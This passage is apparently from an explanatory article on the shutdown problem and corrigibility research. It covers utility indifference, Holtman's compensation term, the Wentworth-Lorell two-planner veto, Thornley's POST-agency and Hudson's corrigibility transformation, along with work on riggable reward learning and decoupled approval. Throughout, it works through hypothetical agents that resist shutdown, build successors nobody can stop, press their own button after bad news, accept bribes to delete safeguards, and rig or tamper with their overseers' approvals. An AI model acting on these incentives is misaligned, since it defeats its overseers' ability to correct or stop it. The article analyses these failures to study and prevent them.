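Under sane betting, the agent prefers the second row to the first, since the courier's destination is the same and the bet is better. Under weak indifference, it prefers the third row to the second, because the third pays 0.1 more whoever wins. It also prefers the fourth row to the third under sane betting, and the first to the fourth under weak indifference, so its preferences form a cycle. The same cycle arises if the event is a press of the button and the agent chooses whether to look dangerous or safe and whether to bet for or against being stopped.

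The proof assumes that, in every situation the agent could face, its preferences aren't circular and its utility function distinguishes at least two outcomes. A commenter suggested that the agent could toss a coin to choose between the second and fourth rows, which earns 0.8 and leaves a 50% chance of war. That gives the agent a reasonable fifth option, but its preferences among the original four remain circular.

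The most important assumption here is that weak indifference compares conditional averages, which an agent can raise by moving cases from one group to another. In the die example, suppose a press doesn't alter the roll. A device that presses after a 1 or a 2 leaves an average of 1.5 in the pressed runs and 4.5 in the others. If it presses after a 3 as well, the averages are 2 and 5. Both averages rise by half a point, though the die is the same. Weak indifference therefore requires the agent to prefer the second device, even if using it loses 0.4 points per roll. An agent that rightly refuses to raise the averages this way violates the condition.

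Another commenter also questioned sane betting, imagining an AI asked to raise human intelligence. It can run careful trials or release a virus that works sooner and also makes people love the AI and never want to stop it. A press is very unlikely in both cases, and the virus brings more U_N, so sane betting requires releasing it.

The post recommends looking for agents that break one of the conditions in clear and limited ways. Karl's agent breaks weak indifference. This is harmless with the die, but if somebody gave the agent a ticket that pays 10 units if anyone presses the button today, it would have a reason to spend up to 10 units on getting someone to press. The designers could have the compensation cancel whatever the agent wins or loses through a press. The agent would then ignore the ticket, but it would also accept the bet against a press, which Karl's agent refused.

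## Designs that do without compensation

The best of these repairs assign a bad outcome its actual value, so the agent no longer profits from the arm. But none of the compensated designs gives the agent a reason to build machines that other people can stop. Soares and colleagues thought this defect was harder to fix than the coin problem, and several researchers have since tried designs without the compensation term.

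### Successors that nobody can stop

Suppose an agent starting a construction project has to write the software for its cranes. Making the cranes halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button takes a little longer, which lowers U_N by 0.1. If the agent includes the safe halt, it expects 10 units of U_N from normal work, and a shutdown is worth 3 under U_S. If it leaves the safe halt out, it expects 10.1 units from normal work, but a shutdown is worth −97 because the cranes keep swinging with nobody controlling them.

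With obedient cranes, the compensation term f brings the agent's payoff after a press to 10, as before. With runaway cranes, f is 10.1 + 97 = 107.1, so the agent receives −97 + 107.1 = 10.1. It therefore gains 0.1 from the runaway cranes whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6 that this holds no matter how small the gain in U_N or how large the loss in U_S.

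Two of their five conditions conflict here. One requires the agent to build only helpers that obey shutdown commands, and another requires it to pursue U_N in every other respect. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until somebody presses the shutdown button will always take the extra 0.1. Designers therefore have to decide how much U_N the agent should give up to keep its helpers stoppable. They can't leave that amount unlimited, because the agent might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

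### The dispute over Holtman's agent

Holtman keeps the compensation term and claims to meet all five conditions. He blames the earlier failure partly on the 2015 model, which places the agent's goal outside the world. Nothing can alter the goal there, so the agent can't lose its shutdown behaviour and has no reason to protect it. Holtman's model stores the goal inside the world, where the agent can overwrite it.

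After the shutdown button is pressed, Holtman's agent receives what an agent with the normal goal could earn from then on, minus what an agent with the shutdown goal could earn. Both amounts already take into account how any coin has landed, so the agent gains nothing from the arm.

In the simulated car factory, the agent with this term never lobbied, however much lobbying power it had. When Holtman also let it rewrite its own goals, it left its shutdown goal unchanged rather than making petrol cars earn as much as electric ones. This is because the formula subtracts what an obedient agent would earn after the button press, so an agent that has corrupted its shutdown goal earns less than that amount and loses the difference.

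John Wentworth, who had co-written a rival proposal, doubted that the design worked. He argued that until someone presses the button, the agent acts as though it will pursue its normal goal for ever, so it should prefer successors that ignore the button. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Holtman's simulation shows the agent declining to build such successors, and that anyone who disagreed must think the simulator had a bug. The commenter offered to program a counterexample. Wentworth suggested one in which the agent builds one of two machines and then makes no further decisions. One machine makes petrol cars for ever, and the other switches to electric cars if the button is pressed.

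This case can be worked out by hand from Holtman's basic formula. Suppose the machine makes one car per step for 20 steps, and someone presses the button halfway through. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 before the press and −2 after it, and an electric car always earns 1. For simplicity, later rewards count as much as early ones.

| | Petrol for ever | Switches after the press |
|---|---|---|
| Earned before the press | 20 | 20 |
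| Earned after the press | −20 | 10 |
| Added: value of later cars under the normal goal | 20 | 10 |
| Subtracted: value of later cars under the shutdown goal | −20 | 10 |
| Total | **40** | 30 |

The agent prefers the machine that nobody can stop, as Wentworth expected. The formula protects the agent's own shutdown goal, because an obedient agent in the same position would have done better. It doesn't protect against a separate machine that even an obedient agent could no longer stop, because the harm then appears in both the earnings and the amount subtracted from them. Holtman adds safeguards to the basic term, so this calculation doesn't refute his full design, but any such safeguard has to give the agent a motive that the compensation doesn't.

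The agent can also be bribed. In one simulation, a visitor offers it free petrol cars if it deletes its compensation term. It refuses 4 cars but accepts 6, and then lobbies to delay the button press. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its goal raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. But Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make an agent in a richer world devote a lot of resources to protecting its goal from giant meteorites, and hand resources to anyone who threatened to rewrite it, even if the threat was barely credible.

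### Two planners with a veto

Wentworth's proposal, written with David Lorell, splits the AI into two planners. One pursues U_N and assumes an outside intervention has fixed the button at "not pressed". The other pursues U_S and assumes an outside intervention has fixed it at "pressed". The AI takes an action only if both planners agree on it, and otherwise falls back on a default, such as doing nothing.

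The planners can immediately agree that whichever of them turns out to be right about the button will control the AI afterwards. Each is certain of being right, so each thinks it is giving up nothing. If somebody presses the button, the shutdown planner takes over and the AI shuts down. Until then, the shutdown planner can veto anything that would leave it worse off than the default. Runaway cranes would leave it 100 units worse off than obedient ones, so it has a strong reason to insist on obedient ones, even though they leave the other planner 0.1 units worse off.

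Neither planner has any use for an arm that costs 1 unit, because the normal planner sets the button by intervention and the shutdown planner expects the button to be pressed anyway.

One commenter thought the planners might still agree to tie the button to good luck. In the commenter's example, three cases are equally likely: somebody presses the button, nobody does, or the AI wins a lottery and gains control of the button. Winning is worth 6 to the normal planner and −6 to the shutdown planner, and the other two cases are worth nothing to either.

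Suppose the AI plans to leave the button alone if it wins the lottery, instead of pressing it. If each planner averaged only over the cases that match its assumption about the button, this plan would raise the normal planner's average from 0 to 3 and the shutdown planner's from −3 to 0, so both would prefer it. Wentworth replied that this treats the planners as conditioning on the button when they are supposed to intervene on it. When they intervene, the lottery win stays in both averages whatever the AI does to the button, so the averages are always 2 and −2 and the plan improves neither.

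Wentworth and Lorell were less sure of this protection than of their other claims, because bets with outsiders might give the AI a new reason to interfere. Jessica Taylor objected that the AI will bet heavily that the button moves independently of the people pressing it, and so will lose money to anyone who knows that it doesn't. Wentworth suggested adding a third planner with an accurate world model, whose only goal is to make money from the other two in the AI's internal betting. Its trades would make the AI's odds sensible again, but he had no good argument either way on whether they would also restore a reason to influence the button. A planner that has bet on the button has an interest in its final state, so the fix looks safe only if this planner has no say in what the AI does.

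The veto also causes practical problems. If the default is to do nothing, the shutdown planner will veto everything unless it prefers some activity to doing nothing. Thornley asked whether the planner would block long-term investments, since it is certain that shutdown will come before they pay off. Wentworth answered that this depends on how the designers write U_S.

Longer tasks need a separate planner for every moment when someone might first press the button. If 1,000 planners each had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a plan, all of them would accept only about one plan in 23,000. The rejections probably wouldn't be independent, though, because planners for neighbouring moments have nearly the same objectives.

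### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) drops both the compensation term and the separate shutdown goal. He calls a possible life of the agent a *trajectory*, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent should have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). It may prefer a five-step life with ten paperclips to a five-step life with nine, but it has no preference between any five-step life and any six-step one. Preferring an option here means only that the agent reliably chooses it, and having no preference means that it chooses at random.

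An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be useless. Thornley answers that competent agents never choose outright how long they run before shutdown, because whatever they do leaves some chance of being stopped at each step. Resisting only makes some lengths more likely than others. He compares this to an ice cream shop where a spinning wheel picks the customer's flavour. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference among lengths won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley calls this property *Neutrality*.

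In his example, an agent that allows shutdown makes one paperclip and is then stopped with 90% probability. If nobody stops it, it makes two more. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip, but its chance of being stopped falls to 10%. On average it makes 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 1.8 if it resists, so an ordinary maximiser resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for short and long lives. It allows shutdown because that gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 in the short life and 3 instead of 2 in the long one.

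Neutrality doesn't settle choices in which one option is better for a short life and the other for a long one, as with most investments. For these Thornley derives a stronger property, *Neutrality+*. The agent works out how well an option does at each length, multiplies each result by a fixed weight and adds them up:

score = Σ w(l) × E[U_N | length l; a].

The sum runs over the possible lengths l, and a is the agent's action. The weights take the place of probabilities, but the agent's actions can't change them. Designers set the weights by training the agent to value gains in some lengths more than gains in others. The rule applies when every length in the sum has some chance of occurring under both options.

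Neutrality+ still contains a conditional expectation, so it is vulnerable to the coin. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for continuing to run and 0.1 for early shutdown, and the coin's payoff arrives before any shutdown takes effect. Suppose too that if the agent just watches, there is a tiny chance of early shutdown for unrelated reasons, so both plans leave both lengths possible, as the rule requires. The table's figures for the plans with an arm or damage ignore that tiny chance.

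| Plan | Average if the agent runs on | Average if it is stopped early | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Build a free arm | 10 | 0 | **9** |
| Build an arm that costs 1 | 9 | −1 | **8** |
| Do 20 units of damage after tails, stopped 90% of the time | 7.3 | −20 | 4.5 |
| Do 20 units of damage after tails, always stopped | 10 | −20 | **7** |

The free arm scores 9 because it moves every tails result into the case that counts for only a tenth. Arbital's fixed-weight design treated the asteroid the same way.

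Bad results still carry some weight in this design, whereas the original compensation cancelled them completely, so the agent has less reason to provoke the overseers. Doing 20 units of damage beats watching only if the overseers stop more than 92% of damaging runs, compared with 80% under the original compensation. Damage of 40 units or more never beats watching, even if the overseers always stop it. The compensated agent, by contrast, could prefer a bigger disaster because people would react to it more reliably.

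### Thornley's answer to the coin

Thornley accepts that Neutrality+ rewards managing the news, and gives an example in which the agent resists shutdown after good news. The agent earns $2 in any case, and a coin flip determines whether it can earn another $3. After a good result, people have an 80% chance of stopping it before it collects the extra money. Beforehand, it could build a robot that resists on its behalf and cuts this chance to 20%. Its average earnings in the longer life are $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it. In the shorter life it earns $2 either way, so a neutral agent builds the robot if doing so costs nothing.

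Thornley nevertheless expects little trouble in practice, because the agent has to bind itself in advance. Once it has seen the coin, resisting shutdown would leave it worse off at every length, and so would causing a shutdown after tails. This is an advantage over the compensated agent, which would want to do damage after tails even without a commitment.

Commitments also use resources. If the robot costs $1, the agent with Neutrality+ doesn't build it. In Thornley's example, with equal weights on the two lengths, the robot is worth building only if it costs less than about 42 cents. But the agent will give up more when the stakes are higher. In the coin example it would give up as many as 4 units for an arm, and a hundred times as much if heads were worth 1,000. Designers therefore can't rely on a fixed cost to deter an agent that handles large sums.

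Thornley also expects the agent to make its commitments openly. Suppose it can build the robot secretly for $1, with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99% chance. It builds the robot openly, because it won't pay anything to avoid being stopped. This reply is more convincing than the appeal to cost, since it follows from the same property that keeps the agent from resisting shutdown. But it works only if the cheapest commitment is also easy to notice, as a robot would be. A line of code that switches the agent off after a bad result may be cheap and hard to notice.

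If a commitment that takes few resources goes unnoticed, Thornley thinks it will probably be harmless, with the agent shutting itself down after all but the very best news. This limits the danger to other people but could make the agent useless. With the weights above and an arm that takes no resources to use, a one-in-a-billion chance of 10 scores about 9, so the agent would prefer it to a certain 8, even though it would almost certainly lose the gamble and then shut itself down.

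### The cost of ignoring the odds

Neutral agents can be reckless even without a coin. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and it earns a further $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance of early shutdown is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals, so honest work brings in $100 on average and theft brings in $3. The agent steals anyway, because theft gives it $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, so they can retrain it to care about the law and try again.

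*Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you will be richer if you don't pay, whether or not you go to jail, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley replies to such comparisons that a taxpayer prefers freedom to jail, while his agent has no preference between a long life and a short one. The agent therefore makes no mistake by its own standards. But its users may well care how long it runs, and they bear the cost when it gives up $100 to gain $1.

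A problem similar to managing the news can arise without an arm. An agent that resists shutdown and survives may take its survival as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to achieve more in a long life. In the paperclip example, suppose it would expect 10 paperclips in the long life after resisting, instead of 2. With equal weights, resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so under Neutrality+ the agent resists. Thornley points out that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. He therefore expects the agent to put very little effort into resisting, and to fail almost every time.

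Thornley also gives a practical answer on successors. An agent that wants helpers can copy itself, and the copies will be neutral too. Making helpers that resist shutdown would probably require a new training process, which is harder to carry out and easier for people to notice. But neutrality itself doesn't require helpers that can be shut down. If the agent's score includes paperclips that its helpers make after it has stopped, helpers that keep running raise that score however long the agent itself runs.

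### Obedience without a payment

Carey and Everitt define *shutdown instructability* by three conditions: obedience (the agent stops when told to), vigilance (the overseer remains able to tell when a shutdown is needed and asks for one), and caution (stopping is safe whenever it happens). Indifference can secure obedience, but it gives the agent no reason to keep its overseer well informed or its work safe to interrupt.

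The definition allows the arm, since an agent can obey, keep its overseer informed and stop safely while pressing its own button after tails. Whether it builds the arm depends on how designers score the plans that satisfy the definition. If they use the average of U_N over all runs, the agent just watches. The hard part is checking vigilance, which requires designers to know what the overseer would notice and how she would respond.

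The corrigibility transformation, which Rubi Hudson proposed in 2025, scores each action as though the agent would refuse any shutdown request, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. The agent must receive the small extra reward for accepting whenever it is ready to accept, even if no request comes. If it were rewarded for each request, it would have a reason to build an arm that required no sacrifice, just to receive more requests.

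Because the score is calculated as if the agent carries on, the runaway cranes still score 0.1 higher than the obedient ones. Hudson's design therefore needs the extension that makes new agents corrigible as well. The agent will also accept bets that pay off only if nobody stops it, a drawback this design shares with several of the repairs.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that an agent might not need a special rule if it treats a shutdown request as information. A dog that has picked up something disgusting wants to eat it, but prefers to obey if its owner tells it to drop it. Similarly, an agent that cares about what people want should take an urgent request to stop as a sign that carrying on would be disastrous. It would then want to shut down, even if it had wanted to continue a moment earlier. It would have no reason to build an arm to press the button itself, because it would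 learn nothing new about the coin from that press.

This depends on the agent having learned roughly the right thing to care about. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing that they are dissatisfied. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

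## Approvals and instructions that decide what the agent is rewarded for

Besides stopping an agent, overseers approve its work, answer its questions and give it instructions. Designers may let these responses decide which goal the agent is rewarded for. Shutdown is a simpler case, because it replaces U_N with U_S. If one goal is easier to satisfy than another, the agent has a reason to seek the response that selects the easier goal.

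### A robot that hands out its own approvals

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot at a concert venue. Half of the guests are adults and half are too young to drink, and a guest looks the right age two times in three. At the door, the robot can give a guest a wristband reading "18 and over", refuse one, or ask for ID and lose 1 unit of reward. A human then checks 1% of the guests at random, corrects any wrong decisions and deducts 1 unit from the robot's reward for each. Later, the robot serves at the bar, where it earns 1 unit for each drink it gives to a guest with a wristband and loses 1 unit for each drink it gives to a guest without one.

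Neither job causes trouble on its own. A robot that works only at the door gives wristbands to the guests who look adult, and a robot that works only at the bar serves anyone wearing one. But a robot that expects to do both jobs gives everybody a wristband, because it earns more that way. If it sorts guests honestly, half of them get a wristband and a drink, and fines cost it 1/300 per guest, so it earns 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.5 per guest. If it gives everybody a wristband, the human catches one guest in 200. The robot pays a fine for that guest and sells a drink to each of the other 199, so it earns 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100 per guest.

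Stricter inspection would need frequent checks or a large fine to change the robot's behavior. With a fine of 1 unit, the human would have to check more than three quarters of the guests before the robot stopped giving wristbands to people who look too young. If the human checked only 1% of guests, the fine would have to be about 249 units, and the robot would then start asking for ID from people who look too young.

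The wristband is an approval that shows the bar who may drink. Once the robot benefits from approvals, almost everyone has a wristband, and wearing one is hardly evidence of age. Armstrong's post *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that is rewarded for admitting users to the hidden parts of a forum if they know the password. (Wireheading means taking control of one's own reward signal.) If the bot can send users any message, it can tell them the password and then ask for it.

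### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Nothing the robot does can change the probability that a guest is a given age, so age is unriggable. The robot can raise the share of guests who have a wristband from one half to 199 in 200, which makes the wristband riggable.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) extends these terms from single events to the whole process by which an agent learns what it should pursue. The agent starts with several candidate reward functions. Its *learning process* is a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate based on the complete record of what the agent did and saw. An agent that acts while it is still learning can interfere with this process by optimising people's feedback, which it can't do if it finishes learning before it acts.

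The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The reward function for becoming a banker is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the one for becoming a doctor yields 1. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
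|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the world, and asking either of them reveals it. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it always works like this. Some rule links each possible environment to a reward function, and the agent only has to find out which environment it is in:

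P(R | record) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | record).

The sum runs over the possible environments, and R is a reward function. The agent can change when it learns, but not what there is to learn.

When the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. It asks the mother, which hardly counts as learning.

The family with independent parents lies in between, because the child's choice of which parent to ask helps to create the answer. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". Asking the mother would make the child certain that banking is the right career, and asking the father would make the child certain that medicine is. No single fact about the right career could make both answers correct.

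Yet the child can't push the answer toward banking, and that is what makes the process unriggable. The *expected reward function*, e, is the mixture of all candidates weighted by their current probabilities. An equal mixture pays half of what the banker's function pays plus half of what the doctor's pays. In an unriggable process,

e(now) = Σ P(answer | action) × e(after that answer)

for every action the agent could take. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a *martingale*. It may move up or down, but its expected next value is always its present value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. Asking either of the independent parents moves the probability of banking from one half to 1 or to 0, equally often, so the average stays at one half.

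Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because nobody can expect evidence about a fixed fact to move their own beliefs in a chosen direction. (Bayesian persuasion, a topic in economics, obeys a similar constraint.)

### Why fixed odds are not enough

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how an agent can exploit an unriggable process. A coin toss decides both the agent's side and its goal. After heads, it plays white and earns 1 if white wins. After tails, it plays black and earns 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two goals without changing the sides. If it does, then after heads it plays white and earns 1 if white *doesn't* win.

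Against an opponent of equal strength, and ignoring draws, the agent expects 0.5 without the swap. With the swap, it only has to lose on purpose, which any player can do, so it expects nearly 1. Each goal still comes up half the time, and the expected reward function is unchanged. The martingale condition fixes how likely each goal is, but the agent is still free to choose what else is true when that goal comes up. An agent uses the same freedom when it shifts a fixed number of button presses onto the runs where a coin lands tails.

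Surprisingly, the two properties are nearly equivalent in theory. According to Theorem 4 of the paper, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart if the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart predicts the same observations and gives the same expected reward function after every complete record, so the agent's best policy is the same under both.

The counterpart can be strange. For the independent parents, the construction assigns an equal mixture of the two careers' rewards whenever the parents would disagree. If both would say "banker", it assigns one and a half times the banker's reward minus half of the doctor's, and the reverse if both would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother doesn't know whether its father would agree, and the average over those two cases is exactly the banker's reward. For the chess game, the construction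 treats the toss that follows a swap and the toss that would have happened without one as two separate coins, although there is only one. The agent then appears to be learning fixed facts about both coins, which gives a designer who knows this little reassurance.

Armstrong's *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes processes that are unriggable but influenceable as unstable, because they generally collapse if the agent can gain extra information. In the example of the independent parents, a child who doesn't know what either parent will say expects a reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, whichever parent it asks. If it first overhears both opinions, it can officially ask a parent who favours banking. At least one parent favours banking in three families out of four, so the child now expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75.

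### Losing reward under every goal

An agent with a riggable process may even accept a loss under every one of its possible goals. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that the child loses 1 unit of reward by asking the mother, whichever career it ends up with. Under either career's reward function, asking the father is 1 unit better. The child asks the mother anyway, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 from asking her and only 1 from asking the father. It would accept any loss below 9 units.

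Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. By their Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy makes such a sacrifice. Relabelling replaces the reward functions with others but keeps the questions and the odds of each answer. An agent with an unriggable process therefore never makes the sacrifice, however the reward functions are relabelled.

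A riggable process can therefore look harmless as long as its particular rewards give the agent no reason to interfere. Designers who use a learning process because they don't yet know the right reward have little basis for assuming that the agent will have no such reason.

### The parents in a gridworld

The same paper tests these ideas with a simulated robot on a four-by-three grid. The money is one step north of the robot's starting square, a stethoscope is one step south, the father is one step west and the mother is two steps east. The banker's reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor's gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per step. The first parent the robot reaches tells it which function is correct. If the robot asks neither parent, it uses an equal mixture of the two functions.

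The standard agent follows these rules as they stand. The counterfactual agent's reward function is whatever the mother would have said if the robot had walked straight to her, even if it never does. The researchers treat that answer as correct and judge both agents by it. They trained the agents with Q-learning and repeated each set-up 1,000 times.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
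|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, either equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the family where the mother says "banker", both agents know in advance what she will say. The counterfactual agent uses that knowledge to reach the money in one step. The standard agent has to hear her answer before it counts, so it goes to the mother and back first, taking five steps. Asking her tells it nothing new and lowers its reward by 0.4 under either reward function.

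If both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent gets more reward by its own calculation if it never asks. Until it asks, half of its reward function is still the banker's, and the money is worth 5 to it. The correct reward function is the doctor's, under which the money is worth nothing and the step reduces the reward by 0.1.

With independent parents, the agent can't steer the answer toward banking, so it saves two steps by asking the father, who is nearer. This would be sensible if either parent's answer were good enough. But the mother would have disagreed half the time, and in those cases the agent ends up with −0.3.

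The experiments leave out the family in which a standard agent would do worst, where the mother would say "doctor" and the father "banker". The agent could ask the father, take the money and count its reward as 9.7, although its true reward would be −0.3.

The grid is small enough that anyone can work out the best policies by hand, so the runs mainly confirm that a simple learner finds them. That learner was Q-learning, which neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, but here it learned to avoid a question. It did so because the designers made the robot's current belief about its reward function part of the situation it learns from, so an answer changes what the robot earns next. An agent doesn't need to understand its overseers to rig their answers in this way.

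### Asking what the overseers would have said

The counterfactual agent's method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an agent that must maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what somebody wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't change the function. If it refers to whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If it refers to what the envelope *would have* contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write one, but what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

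Designers choose a *default policy*, such as walking straight to the mother. For each possible environment, they work out what would happen under that policy and which reward function the learning process would then select. The agent only has to estimate what would have happened under the default policy, not follow it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a *policy counterfactual* and apply it to the wristband robot. Their default policy is to ask every guest for ID. This would be a poor way to run the venue, because the robot would lose 1 unit per guest on average, but only adults would get wristbands. The robot now earns 1 unit for serving someone who would have received a wristband under the default policy and loses 1 unit for serving someone who wouldn't. Serving a guest who looks too young is therefore worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and giving that guest a wristband doesn't improve this. As a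 result, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults.

The drawback of this method is that the real wristband no longer controls the robot. Suppose a bouncer cuts the wristband off an adult who has had too much to drink. The robot keeps serving this guest because the guest would have passed an ID check. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method doesn't help people who want control in the actual world. Armstrong and colleagues similarly conclude that a learning process that humans can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to decide a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

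*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares this remedy with several others. The test case is a robot whose program mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks. If the robot passes its user, the user changes the program to reward diamonds and penalise rocks. The robot can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain tiles.

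A standard agent changes its reward function so that both rocks and diamonds earn a reward, then collects both. If an agent judges the future by its present reward function and foresees that a correction from the user would change its behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks. A counterfactual agent whose default policy is to visit the user can predict the correction and collect diamonds. A *direct learner*, which treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal, goes to the user as soon as it can.

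The counterfactual agent and the direct learner can't gain by changing the goal, but both still gain by finding out what it is. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to find out. The counterfactual agent also ignores a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. The direct learner ignores a correction it judges uninformative, and it may misjudge this if its designers gave it a wrong model of how people's feedback relates to what they want.

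### Keeping real-time control

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *causal counterfactual*, which is meant to keep the robot's decisions dependent on the real wristband. It uses the human who checks 1% of the guests. The robot earns 1 unit for serving a checked adult and loses 1 unit for serving a checked minor. Serving an unchecked guest doesn't change its reward.

At the door, the robot can't change a guest's age or the human's random choice, so it gains nothing at the bar from handing out extra wristbands. At the bar, the robot uses the wristband to decide whether to serve. If a guest is wearing one, the human can't have checked this guest and found a minor, because the human would have removed it. In the only remaining case where the drink matters, the robot earns reward by serving, so it serves. If a guest has no wristband, the only case where the drink matters is one where the robot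 loses a unit by serving, so it refuses.

The general definition uses a pair of unriggable events, one standing in for the approval and one for its absence. Whatever the agent does, neither event may be more likely than what it stands in for. Each must be independent of the reward attached to it, and at least one must remain possible at all times. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, once it is certain whether the approval will occur, the agent pursues the corresponding reward. The independence condition excludes the chess game, where one coin selects both the goal and the agent's side.

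The random check serves the same purpose as the unreliable wire in Armstrong's version of utility indifference, and it has similar weaknesses. If the robot can tell that nobody checked a particular guest, neither event is possible, and the wristband no longer matters for that guest. A drink for a guest who looks adult and wears a wristband is also worth only 2/299, or about 0.007, so a penalty of 0.01 for the effort of serving each drink would stop the robot serving them, unless the designers scaled the reward up. If the designers want the bouncer to have the same authority as the human with the ID check, they must include his decisions in the definitions of the two events too.

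Another option is to compensate the robot for its change of goal when it moves from the door to the bar, much as Slepnev's device compensates Bob. The compensation cancels whatever the robot would gain in drinks by giving out extra wristbands. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to guests who look adult, and later serves everyone who has one. This method needs no default policy or random check, but it makes the robot at the door ignore anything that would help at the bar, including harmless preparation.

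*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes protecting live feedback during training by separating the action an agent takes from the action its supervisor judges. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from her answer.

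Suppose honest work deserves a score of 1 and pressing a certain button deserves 0, but the button adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor gives at that step. An ordinary learner gets 10 for pressing and 1 for working, so it learns to press. A decoupled learner asks the supervisor about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it presses the button half the time, the button adds 5 on average to the score for either action. Working then scores 6 and pressing scores 5, so the learner learns to work.

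In a simulated 3D environment, standard algorithms learned to tamper with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. The proof assumes that tampering raises every score by the same amount, so it fails if an agent can persuade its supervisor to favor button presses in particular. The proof also assumes that the supervisor can foresee an action's long-term consequences well enough to judge it in advance. The experiments met this requirement by using an artificial approval signal.

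*Corrigibility Transformation* aims to let overseers update an agent's goal and override the agent mid-action. It treats updates like shutdown requests, scoring each action as though the agent would refuse them without penalty. Hudson reports that this led agents in gridworlds to accept corrections, and had the same effect on language models given the goal in their prompts.

### When feedback changes what it measures

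Approval is harder to protect if the agent can change the people who give it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He would rate the first one at −100 but, after becoming a conspiracy theorist, would rate each further one at +100. A system that maximises the total of the ratings he gives at each step would convert him, because over three steps it collects −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

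Designers could judge everything by Bob's original preferences instead. That protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes in conspiracies when the system first learns what he wants, it will keep him believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. A default policy can have the same effect, since it ties the agent to what people would have said before they could learn anything from the agent. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards influence people may not want or is so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many settings.

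With language models, approvals are usually comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people choose the better of two responses, and developers train the model to produce more responses like the chosen ones. People choose one response from every pair, so the model can't increase the number of approvals. But as in the chess game, it can affect what correlates with them.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a small model to give good answers containing the word "AI" and poor answers without it. GPT-4.1 then judged the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But after the small model was trained on these judgements, the share of its answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%. Each comparison recorded which answer won but not why, so the training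 rewarded the word along with the quality.

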